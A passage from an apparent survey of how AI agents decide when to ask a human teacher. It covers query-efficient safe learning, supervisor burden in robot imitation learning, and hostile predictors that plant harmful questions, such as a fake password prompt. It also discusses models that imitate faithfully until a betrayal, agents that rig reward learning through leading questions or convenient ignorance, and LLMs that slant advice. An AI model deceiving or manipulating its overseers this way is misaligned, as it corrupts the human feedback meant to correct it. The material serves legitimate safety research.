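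Suppose *L* is 1, there are about 31,600 sections, and the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 30,600 of the sections, so it has to guess there and takes the wrong action about 484,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only about one in 126,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is 2%. With 100 million steps, 10,000 questions and a million sections, that chance falls to about four in a million.

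The number of sections has to be larger than the number of questions, or the agent could ask about every section. It also has to be smaller than the number of steps. With one section for every step, the dangerous actions would be so mild that even an agent that was wrong every time would have a better than 60% chance of surviving.

This is a worst case in which the teacher's choices follow no pattern from one section to the next. Real rules about danger usually have some pattern, such as never deleting the only copy of something. An agent can exploit a pattern only if it knows roughly what kind to look for.

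### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher's policy belongs to a class the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two ways. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. For rules like "delete everything above a certain age", it is 1, because no such rule deletes a newer file and keeps an older one. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner by choosing inputs one at a time. For the same rules, it is infinite, because the adversary can keep halving the range of possible age limits.

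The regret and the query rate both go to zero if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. They also do if it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that the adversary chooses only the probability distribution each input is drawn from, and that distribution cannot be too concentrated in any one place. This stops the adversary from repeatedly aiming at the boundary.

The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. At each step it does the following:

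1. With a small probability, it asks the teacher whatever the input is, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. If it has not asked, it picks a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. It checks whether the teacher has ever taken that same action for a sufficiently similar input. If so, it acts. If not, it asks.

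The weights keep the number of wrong actions low, and the check limits the harm from each one by letting the agent repeat only what the teacher did in a similar case. On the laptop, the agent could delete a folder on its own only if the owner had already deleted, rather than kept, a very similar one.

Much depends on what "very like it" means. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on size alone would mislead the agent. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better measure would treat the two spots as far apart. That is true, but an agent with such a measure already knows that 3 mm matters, which is the sort of thing it was supposed to learn by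 asking. Similarly, two photographs on the laptop may have the same size, type and date, while only one of them has a copy elsewhere.

### Mistakes that change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and the model compares the agent and the teacher on the same inputs. The 2025 paper allows for the agent's actions to change the situations it faces later, as when it deletes its owner's files. The agent must also earn reward, and it is never reset to the start. There can be infinitely many situations, so it cannot ask about each one in turn, as agents could in two models from 2019.

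The new definition of regret compares the reward the agent earns in the situations it reaches with the reward the teacher would have earned in the situations the teacher would have reached. If the teacher goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, every later step adds to the agent's regret. Under some earlier definitions, this agent would have counted as successful, since nothing it does in Hell makes any difference.

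The proof splits the regret into two parts. One measures how much worse the agent's situations are than the teacher's, and the other measures how much worse its actions are within those situations. Plaut and colleagues show that their sum is at most *T* + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe. Since that regret shrinks towards zero, the total grows more slowly than *T*, and the average loss per step approaches zero. An agent can do nearly as well as its teacher while asking less and less, even if some mistakes are irreparable.

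But the share of steps on which the agent asks can fall extremely slowly. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the number of queries grows roughly as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 queries if *n* is 1 and 530,000 if *n* is 10. To halve the share of steps on which it asks, the agent must run 16 times as long if *n* is 1 and about four million times as long if *n* is 10. This is because the agent learns only from its queries and has to cover the whole space of situations with them. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of examples would help a lot. They also say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure similarity perfectly.

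### Imitating a person cautiously

An AI can also decide when to ask by looking for disagreement between models of the teacher. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that starts with a collection of these models. Each model assigns a probability to every action the teacher might take, and its weight rises when it predicts the teacher's choices well. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. It then gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the models it kept. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the teacher with the remaining probability.

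Suppose the agent on the laptop has two models of what its owner does with old folders, and α is 0.1.

| | Delete | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (weight 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B (weight 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lower of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both models have enough weight to stay. The agent deletes the folder with probability 0.3, keeps it with probability 0.1, and asks the owner with the remaining probability, 0.6. If it asks and the owner keeps the folder, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to "keep", which gives 0.06 for A and 0.28 for B. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.18 and 0.82. After a second answer like this, A's weight is 0.03, below the threshold, so A drops out. Model B's probabilities add up to 1 on their own, so the agent stops asking.

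If A was correct, the agent is now stuck with the wrong model, since it learns only from the teacher's choices. This is unlikely, because an owner who behaves like A would keep two folders in a row only 1% of the time. Cohen and his co-authors prove that the probability that the agent always keeps the true model under consideration is at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is the model's starting weight. For model A, this is 83%. Lowering α to 0.001 raises the guarantee to 99.8%, but the agent then asks more questions, because it drops A only after four such answers instead of two.

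This rule distinguishes the agent's ignorance from the owner's unpredictability. If both models predicted that the owner deletes half of all such folders, the agent would toss a coin and never ask, because no answer would help it tell the models apart.

Using the lowest probability also makes the imitator cautious. As long as the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator is never more likely than the teacher to choose an action by itself. Including the times it asks, the probability of any action at a given step is at most twice what it would be with the teacher in charge. If the owner would delete a certain folder one time in a million, the risk of deletion at that step is at most two in a million. Over a long run the guarantee is much weaker. An event that is extremely unlikely with the teacher in charge stays unlikely with the imitator, but the proven bound on its probability falls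 very slowly as the event becomes rarer.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant recommendation, an employee decides on four features, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature one third of the time, two thirds of the time or always, which makes 531,441 possible models of the employee. Clients quit once it's clear that the recommendations don't match their tastes, or immediately if a feature they always want is missing. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions, and no client ever quit.

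That is 1.5% of the steps, but a client needed a recommendation on only about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the decisions. This is far better than the theory guarantees. Cohen's group prove a limit on the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. With equal starting weights, this limit is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> for the travel agency, so it does not constrain a run of 32,768 steps.

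However, the employee in the simulation was one of the models in the collection. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computer model will never match a real person exactly. They also say they have no general advice for choosing α, because it requires guessing the true model's weight. A hostile model in the collection could even disagree on purpose. Plaut's group also give weights to possible policies, but they avoid the Bayesian inference that Cohen's imitator uses to update its weights, because it can take too much computation in complex environments. Their agent relies on a measure of similarity to decide when a case is unfamiliar, and a reliable measure may be just as hard to get.

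### Budgets for a robot's supervisor

The theorems count ten questions in a row as ten questions, and ten questions spread over a day as ten questions too. To a person with other work to do, the second is much worse. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on someone who supervises a learning robot as

*B* = *L* × *C* + *D*

Here *C* is the number of times control switches between the robot and the person, *L* is the time each switch takes, and *D* is the number of actions the person performs, each of which takes one unit of time. If the person takes over ten times for two actions each, control switches 20 times and the burden is 20*L* + 20. If the person takes over twice for ten actions each, control switches four times and the burden is 4*L* + 20. With *L* at 10, the burden is 220 in the first case and 60 in the second, although the person performs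 20 actions in both.

An earlier algorithm, SafeDAgger, uses a neural network to predict whether the robot's next action would differ too much from the supervisor's. It gives the supervisor control when the predicted difference rises above a threshold and returns control to the robot when the prediction falls below the same threshold, so control can switch back and forth. LazyDAgger hands over control in the same way, but the robot resumes only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. It measures this difference by comparing the robot's proposed actions with the supervisor's actual actions instead of predicting it.

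In three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger on average. It also needed 88% fewer supervisor actions than DAgger, an older method that asks for the right action in every situation the robot meets. The supervisor in these simulations was another trained program. On a real robot arm that handled fabric, LazyDAgger again made 60% fewer switches and had a 60% higher success rate. But in a simulated fabric task it needed more supervisor actions than SafeDAgger, so it is the better choice only when interruptions are very burdensome. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's movements so that the robot encounters a wider range of situations, which is reasonable when handling cloth but unsuitable for surgery.

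*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor set the budget directly, as the share of steps on which the robot should ask for help. The robot asks when a situation is novel enough or risky enough. It measures novelty by training several copies of its policy on different samples of the data and checking how much their actions differ. It measures risk as 1 minus its estimated chance of completing the task. Risk matters because a familiar situation can still require precision, as when a robot brings a fork close to someone's mouth. With a budget of 1%, the robot asks when either score is higher than in 99% of the situations it has encountered so far.

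When human help was available during testing, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in every trial of a simulated peg-fitting task and a physical cable-routing task. In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. Compared with the next best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved people's performance on their own task by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%, and participants reported less mental load and frustration.

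This is good evidence that well-chosen interruptions help both sides. But the budget depends on how busy the supervisor is, not on how dangerous the work is. If 3% of the folders on the laptop hold something irreplaceable, an agent with a 1% budget will not ask about most of them, even if it ranks the folders perfectly. The robot also makes requests on a roughly constant share of steps, so the supervisor's total workload grows for as long as the robot runs.

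The novelty trigger may be weaker than these results suggest. In 2026, Plaut reported experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and kept going. They then let the agent ask a teacher to take over for the rest of the level. Several sophisticated methods that decided when to ask by detecting unfamiliar situations, including one based on disagreement within a group of networks, did no better than asking at random.

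One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at each step, so the longer the agent went without finding the coin, the more likely it was to have received help. This worked only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no damage. In a task where mistakes do damage, help would often come too late. Plaut suspects that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new position is a subtler change than those they are usually used to detect. The difference between a folder with the only copies of some photographs and a folder of duplicates is even less visible.

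### If asking does harm or the answer is wrong

All of these methods limit the number of questions, but they assume that a question at most takes up some of the teacher's time. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, an agent that asks receives exactly the payoff of the teacher's action, so asking adds no risk. Suppose each question has a one in 10,000 chance of doing irreparable harm, perhaps by revealing a secret. The 487 questions in the travel agency would then have about a 5% chance of causing such harm, and an agent that asks 32,000 questions in a million steps would have about a 96% chance. A longer run makes harm more likely because the total number of questions rises, even though the share of steps with a question falls. A sublinear number of questions is therefore not enough for safety, and the number of questions multiplied by the harm per question also has to go to zero.

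Wrong answers do different damage in each model. In the simple KWIK algorithm, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct hypothesis. The learner can protect itself by asking the same question repeatedly. Li and colleagues give a formula for how many times a learner must observe a random outcome to estimate its probability. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 observations. But repetition helps only if the errors are independent. An owner who has forgotten about the photographs will give the same wrong answer every time, and a tired owner may become less reliable with each repetition.

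Plaut's agents apply each answer to all similar cases, even when the answer is wrong. The theorems still hold, because they only guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as the teacher. If the owner would have deleted the photographs by mistake, an agent that deletes them has zero regret. The strongest guarantees for the imitator also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the behavior of the teacher and the environment doesn't depend on who chose the earlier actions. A teacher who becomes careless after many questions breaks this condition.

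*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) drops the assumption that answers are reliable. Its learner simultaneously works out which experts are worth asking and how to correct their answers, and the guarantee includes the errors the learner makes while it is still learning the corrections. This suits an expert who errs consistently, such as a doctor who always overestimates a risk. The method assumes a fixed rule for correcting each expert, so it would work poorly for someone whose errors change for reasons the learner cannot observe.

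Harmful questions are harder to deal with, because these agents ask when they are unsure. If an unfamiliar situation also makes it unclear whether a question is safe, the agent cannot find out by asking. It then faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem, with the question as one of the two doors. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows that an agent can learn without a teacher if it can always safely do nothing. The agent starts by acting in familiar situations and gradually acts in less familiar ones, on the assumption that rewards do not drop sharply from one situation to the next. But this method relies on harmless inaction instead of harmless questions. When the laptop's disk is full and a backup is due that night, asking and doing nothing may both cause harm.

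## Questions chosen to mislead or harm the teacher

Several of the methods described so far, including Cohen's imitator and ReQueST, ask the teacher when a learner's models disagree. This uses the teacher's time well, but whatever causes a disagreement then influences what the teacher reads. A learner that asks very few questions can still do harm if something has gone wrong with how it picks them.

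### One answer a day

An open problem from 2016 shows why disagreement is an attractive guide for choosing questions. A system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say. The person has time to answer only one of them, and the system trains on that answer. A day is bad if even one of the 100,000 predictions is unacceptable. The goal is to have as few bad days as possible, even if the errors occur in the worst possible places.

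The problem assumes that the system predicts well overall, as measured by log loss. This penalty is higher when the predictor gave the correct answer a lower probability. A predictor that gave the correct answer a probability of one half loses one bit, and one that gave it a quarter loses two. Some ideal predictor always does acceptably well, and over any series of training examples the system loses at most 10 bits more than the ideal predictor. On a bad day, the system's expected loss over all the day's questions is at least one bit more than the ideal predictor's.

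If the system picks at random which question to ask the person, that question accounts for an average of 1/100,000 of the extra bit on a bad day. The allowance of 10 bits can therefore last for 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, which is more than 2,700 years. Nearly all of the questions the person answered would be ones the system already handled well.

No method can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. An allowance of 10 bits fits a case with 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, equally plausible hypotheses, only one of which is right. In the worst case, each wrong hypothesis errs on a single question of its own, so each answer exposes just one of them. A standard method achieves this figure if the system has an explicit list of hypotheses and good ones hold at least a thousandth of the total weight. The method has the person answer, each day, the question on which the hypotheses disagree most.

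This reduces the total number of bad days from 2,700 years' worth to less than three years' worth, because settling a disagreement always exposes at least one wrong hypothesis. The problem remained open because a powerful predictor may be opaque and have no list of hypotheses to check. Such a system could look for questions it expects to get wrong, but a surprising answer proves little by itself, since the ideal predictor might have been surprised too.

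### A question planted by a hostile predictor

A simplified version of the problem has several predictors, one of which is good. The others may be hostile, meaning that they produce whatever predictions would serve some purpose other than accuracy. Searching for disagreements among them can then backfire:

1. The system cannot tell which predictors are hostile.
2. It searches for questions on which the predictors disagree, including questions that would never have come up otherwise.
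3. A predictor creates a disagreement just by giving a different answer. A hostile one can agree with the good predictor about everything except a single strange question.
4. The search finds that question, and the system shows it to the person.
5. Reading the question does the damage.

The person's answer exposes the hostile predictor, but only after the harm is done. The system never has to act on a bad prediction, so a safeguard that checks only its actions would miss the attack. On the laptop, the strange question might be a long, convincing security warning followed by "Would you type your password here?" The owner has to read the warning to answer the question, even though the agent needs only the answer.

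How much a hostile predictor can do depends on how many questions the search covers. The person who raised this objection later conceded that the original proposal "will work fine" with 100,000 questions, and explained that they had been imagining 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Choosing one of 100,000 questions conveys at most about 17 bits, which is too few to spell a random four-letter word. Choosing one of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> can convey a million bits, or about 125,000 characters of text, so a hostile predictor that can steer a search through every possible text can write almost anything it likes. If the search covers only a day's real questions, the predictor can only pick one of them.

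### Asking only about what comes up

The proposed remedy is for the system to take questions in the order they arise and deal with each before seeing the next. Like a "knows what it knows" learner, it answers when the predictors that have done well so far agree, and asks the person when they differ significantly. It then uses the person's answer and updates every predictor's score. Here, though, some of the predictors may be hostile as well as wrong.

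Suppose the agent on the laptop has five deterministic predictors of whether its owner would delete or keep a folder. Predictor A is always right, the other four are hostile, and the agent drops any predictor that makes a mistake.

| Folder | A | B | C | D | E | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old installers | Delete | Delete | Delete | Delete | Delete | The agent deletes it |
| Tax returns | Keep | Delete | Keep | Keep | Keep | The owner keeps it and B drops out |
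| Duplicate music | Delete | – | Keep | Keep | Delete | The owner deletes it and C and D drop out |
| Browser cache | Delete | – | – | – | Delete | The agent deletes it |
| Family photographs | Keep | – | – | – | Delete | The owner keeps it and E drops out |

The agent asks three questions and then never has to ask again. It would have asked four, the most that five predictors can require, if C and D had been wrong about different folders. E also doesn't cause the agent to delete the photographs, because its disagreement with A makes the agent ask.

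E cannot add a folder to the list or write the question, but it can still choose the timing. It can predict correctly for months, then disagree while the owner is on a plane and the disk is filling up, or while the owner is sharing the screen with a client. If the agent were driving a car, stopping to ask could itself be dangerous. Four hostile predictors can cause four interruptions like this if they take turns, but if they all disagree with A about the same folder, one answer removes them all.

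A badly timed question can also get a misleading answer. The example assumes that the owner would always make the same choice about a given folder. But if the owner is so tired one night that they would click "delete" on anything, E can disagree with A then. The owner deletes the photographs, A is ruled out because it predicted that the owner would keep them, and the agent is left with E.

One partial solution is to predict which questions will come up and settle the disputed ones at a convenient time. The search for these questions has to be weak. It should not inspect the predictors' internal workings or go through a huge number of candidates, because either would help a hostile predictor put a carefully tailored question in front of the person. The agent on the laptop could list the 1,000 folders it expects to deal with this month and ask about the disputed ones on a quiet afternoon. A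 hostile predictor that controlled which of the 1,000 folders the agent asked about would convey about 10 bits.

This protection can leave a system unprepared for rare hazards. If the system asks only about what comes up, or soon will, it may not ask about a hazard until the hazard arrives, when there may be no time for an answer. ReQueST's agent learned about the trap because it could ask about places it had never been.

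The remedy also assumes that naturally occurring questions are safe to read, but whether they are safe depends on where they come from. An agent that sorts email will receive messages that strangers wrote to deceive people. A hostile predictor could wait for a suitable message and then disagree about it, without having to invent a harmful question.

### Questions that contain other questions

The person who posed the original problem doubted that the remedy would work for systems that break a question into smaller ones. Suppose someone wants to know how many prime numbers have exactly 100 binary digits. They might ask the system how many begin with 10 and how many begin with 11, and the system might predict how a person would split each of those questions. With starting strings of up to 100 digits, there are about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible questions. An error in any of them could affect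 the final answer, but almost none will ever come up on its own, so the system cannot just wait for disagreements to appear.

The reply was that the system can trace a disagreement down from the top-level question. If two predictors give different totals, they must disagree either about what a person would do with the question or about the answer to one of the smaller questions. If it is the latter, the system moves to that smaller question and repeats the process. In the prime number example, this takes about 100 steps instead of 10<sup>30</sup>.

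The method works only if the questions it reaches are safe to show a person. If one is unsafe, the system probably has a problem anyway, because it is already predicting how a person would respond to reading that question. The objector accepted this and withdrew the complaint, adding that breaking questions up makes the problem subtler but does not rule out the approach.

The objector also wanted the system to invent problem cases in advance, which the remedy cannot quite do, and the exchange did not settle this worry. They tentatively suggested making invented cases look much like the ones that will actually appear. ReQueST's penalty on unrealistic trajectories does something similar, though it was meant to keep the questions sensible rather than to stop a hostile predictor from choosing them.

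### How likely are hostile predictors?

None of this matters if no predictors are hostile. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine one reason to expect hostile predictors, which they attribute to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A good predictor has to consider many explanations for its data, and one is that intelligent beings somewhere else produced the data on the off chance that a predictor was simulating them. These beings would imitate people perfectly until an important moment, then make a "mistake" that served their own interests. Predictors tend to favour simple explanations, and this one rests on the simple idea that intelligent beings pursue their interests.

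Cohen and Hutter reply that the full explanation is far from simple. The beings would have to pick out our world from all the worlds worth manipulating, and then the right place in it to copy. The alternative explanation, that the data came directly from that place, requires the same details but no beings. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

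This is a good answer to a strange story, which Cohen and Hutter note Christiano considers only possibly correct. But they conclude only that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. A predictor can do far less harm than that and still show a teacher one harmful question. Someone could also make a predictor hostile by tampering with its training data, without any otherworldly beings being involved.

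Cohen and Christiano had argued about this before, in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post about Cohen's imitator. Christiano described a case with *N* hypotheses, only one of them correct, and Cohen agreed that ruling out the others could take *N* steps. But Cohen found the case preposterous as a description of the real world, and expected at least half of the leading wrong models to fail on an ordinary observation. Starting from a million hypotheses, ruling out half of the remaining ones at each step would take about 20 steps instead of a million.

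Christiano replied that this might hold for a while, but a competent hostile model would hardly ever make a visible error. It might also be simpler than the honest one. If an honest model takes 100 more bits to describe, there could be about 2<sup>100</sup> hostile models that are simpler than it. Cohen thought honest models were probably simpler, because a hostile model has to compute both the right answer and when to betray its users. Christiano answered that part of a program can be more complex than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. Neither could measure the length of these descriptions, so both relied on intuition.

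In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule for choosing between two actions. Suppose hostile hypotheses hold at most 10% of the weight at the start. The system acts only if the hypotheses favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than 10 percentage points. Otherwise, it asks the teacher. For example, if hypotheses with 50% of the weight favour deleting a folder, 30% favour keeping it and earlier answers have ruled out the rest, the system deletes it. Even if all the hostile hypotheses favour deletion, the other hypotheses still favour it by 40% to 30%. If the split is instead 42% for deletion and 38% against, the system asks.

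Christiano agreed that this limits the number of questions, at least if the person's answers are not random. But the limit depends on how much weight the hostile hypotheses have compared with the true one, and Christiano thought there was a significant chance that this ratio was 2<sup>100</sup> or more. No person could answer that many questions. Kosoy also assumed that asking the user can never make safe behaviour unsafe, and added, "this can and should be questioned but let it slide for now". The argument about planted questions contradicts this assumption.

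Evan Hubinger, who introduced the term "inner alignment" for this family of problems, first objected that Cohen had avoided the hard part by assuming that the trained model reasons perfectly. Rohin Shah pointed out that Cohen had assumed perfect reasoning in the process that selects the models, not in the models themselves, any of which could still be hostile. Hubinger accepted the correction but still thought that most of the danger came from the ways real training differs from that ideal. In particular, networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. If they share a fault, they won't disagree about it, and the system will have no reason to ask. This is a more ordinary worry than a hostile predictor, and it fits the CoinRun experiments, where using disagreement within a group of networks to decide when to ask worked no better than chance.

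### When the learner gains from one answer

A learner can mislead its teacher even without hostile predictors if it gets more reward for certain answers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn what they should be rewarded for while already trying to maximise that reward. They mention an algorithm that has an incentive to reveal a secret password to the user while asking for it, because the algorithm does better when the user enters the right password.

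Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". If the child knows their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they will ask their mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because they chose it by choosing whom to ask.

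Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's own behaviour can change what it should expect to learn. Let *h* be a full history of the agent's actions and observations, and *P*(*R* | *h*) the probability that the process settles on the reward function *R* after that history. The average reward function is then

*e*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *P*(*R* | *h*) *R*

The process is unriggable if the expected value of *e*(*h*) is the same for every policy the agent could follow. The child's process fails this test, because asking the mother gives the banker's reward function and asking the father gives the doctor's.

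A stricter condition is that the process should be uninfluenceable. This means that facts about the world fix the right reward function, and the agent's questions can only reveal those facts. Whether the child's process meets either condition depends on what the parents might say:

| The parents' answers | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the same answer, which is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor" | No | No |
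| Each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", whatever the other says | No | Yes |
| The mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

In the middle case, each parent has a 50% chance of answering "banker", so the child cannot make that answer more or less likely by choosing which parent to ask. But if the parents would give different answers, the child's choice of parent still decides the career.

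An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process counts as unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

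The agent on the laptop could rig its learning through the wording of a question. Suppose it earns a reward of 10 for emptying the backup folder if the owner wants that, and 1 for sorting through the files if the owner wants that instead. The owner says yes 90% of the time when asked "Remove redundant backups?" but only 20% of the time when asked "Delete 212 photographs that may have no other copy?" The expected rewards are 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 for the first wording and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 for the second. An agent that learns from its rewards will come to prefer the misleading question, even though nobody designed it to mislead.

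### Pointless questions and convenient ignorance

Armstrong's team built the career example as a small grid in which the agent can walk to the father, the mother, a pile of money or a stethoscope. Each step lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. The father is closer than the mother, and the researchers counted the mother's answer as correct.

Even when the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it walked over to ask her before fetching the money. It ended up with 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have had by going straight to the money. The question was pointless, but under the agent's learning process the money did not fully count as a reward until the agent had heard the answer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a certain loss like this one, where it ends up worse off under every reward function it might learn.

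When both parents would say "doctor", the agent did not ask. Without an answer, the process treated each career as equally likely to be right, so taking the money appeared to be worth 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). By the correct standard, the agent earned −0.1, while an agent that fetched the stethoscope earned 0.9. This is a serious problem for any safety method that relies on an agent asking when unsure, because an agent can sometimes do better by its own measure if it stays unsure.

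When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to earn 5.2, but by the mother's standard it earned an average of only 2.45. Walking to the mother would have earned 5.0.

### Learning what the teacher would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn what the answer would have been if it had behaved in a fixed default way. Suppose an agent's instructions are to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. It can rig this by writing the message itself. Forging the message achieves nothing if the agent must instead maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on. In the grid experiments, the default was to walk straight to the mother, and agents that used it made none of the three mistakes.

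For the agent on the laptop, the default might be to show the owner a plain list of the files. Whatever question the agent actually asked, it would then have to estimate how the owner would have responded to that list. A yes to "Remove redundant backups?" would be weak evidence of that response, so the agent would gain little from the slanted wording.

The method has several drawbacks. The agent observes the answer it is trying to learn only if it follows the default, so it needs a good model of the owner. Designers must choose a sensible default, because an agent whose default is a misleading question will learn the wrong answer. They must also define what counts as asking, and who counts as the owner, precisely enough that the agent cannot exploit gaps in the definitions.

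The largest drawback may be lost flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers have to settle a lot in advance. This is a big loss because people often find out what they want by watching an agent and correcting it. The researchers also have an algebraic method that makes a process unriggable, but the chess program shows that this is not enough to prevent manipulation. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to change.

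### Leading questions from language models

A leading question steers the answer, for instance by taking something for granted or hinting at which answer is better. There is more evidence that language models slant their advice than their questions. *SparkMe* (2026) reports an audit of two AI systems that interview people, SparkMe and MimiTalk. Another language model graded how leading their questions were, and gave the worst grade to only two questions from SparkMe and three from MimiTalk. This suggests that models can ask fairly neutral questions when that is their job. But unlike the agent on the laptop, these interviewers have no task to finish afterwards, so no answer makes their work easier.

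In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) studied advice by giving six models 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt or whether a small team should use one software design or another. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, they had it argue for an assigned side or help a user who was already leaning one way.

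Two other models then scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to how strongly it supported the side the first model had chosen. The average of the scores for users who agreed with that side and users who disagreed measures how strongly the model favors its own position, and half the difference measures how far it follows the user. If a model scores 3 when the user agrees with it and 1 when the user disagrees, it favors its own position by 2 points, and the user's view shifts the score by 1.

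All six models could argue either side almost perfectly when the researchers assigned one. But when the models helped a user think a question through, they criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time if they had chosen the opposite side, and 16% of the time if they had chosen the same side. In 85% of these critical replies, the model never mentioned its own view.

On public policy, three of the models mostly went along with the user, Grok 4.6 tended to push its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B usually declined to give a verdict. Sonnet disclosed its own view in 42% of its critical replies, compared with 1% for Grok. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training determines how much a model steers people, whether or not its developers intended this.

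The experiment measured what the models wrote but did not test whether it changed anyone's mind. The researchers cite earlier studies in which a model's advice shifted people's judgments even when they knew it came from a bot, and one in which ordinary conversation had an effect too small to detect. Still, an agent often has to explain the options before asking a person to choose between them. If the explanation is slanted, the agent may record its own preference as the person's.

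A fair question can also make people less careful about the advice that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

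The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with errors. They were also more likely to accept an error about something the assistant had asked about. For example, a plan might respect someone's wish to have a professional install the lock but miss the deadline for installing it.

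The assistant also tailored its recommendations to people's answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the better fit. In practice, questions and tailoring usually come together. An agent on the laptop might ask whether the owner would rather sort old files by date or by project, then propose a plan that follows the answer but also deletes the only copies of the photographs. The owner may be less likely to notice the deletion after answering the question, even though the question itself isn't misleading.

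## Questions whose content is hazardous

A question can do harm even if its wording is fair and no hostile predictor helped to choose it. Suppose a company's agent is closing old accounts and writes to someone the company has just fired: "Your payroll login still works. Do you need it, or can I remove it?" The agent has a good reason to ask, and everything it writes is true, but a person with a grudge now knows they can still get into the payroll system.

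### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of risk in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom leaves out false information, so a question with a false premise is a different problem. He also leaves out commands, such as a dictator's order to invade a country. An owner's click on "Yes, delete" works like a command, so the resulting loss of files isn't an information hazard either.

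Most questions state or imply facts, and those facts can be hazardous in several ways. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, because a capable person can work those out once they know roughly what to try. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public, because this saves people who want to do damage from searching through many options for the most potent ones.

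The question about erasing a hospital's patient records is harmless because the IT manager already knows that someone could erase them. It would be hazardous if the agent had found an unprotected account able to erase the records and described that account in a message the whole department could read.

Attention hazards are a particular problem for learners that choose their questions well. ReQueST searches for the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which in a racing game means a car leaving the road. In a field like computer security, the same search would produce a list of the most damaging attacks the learner could find, and the teacher's labels would confirm which ones were damaging.

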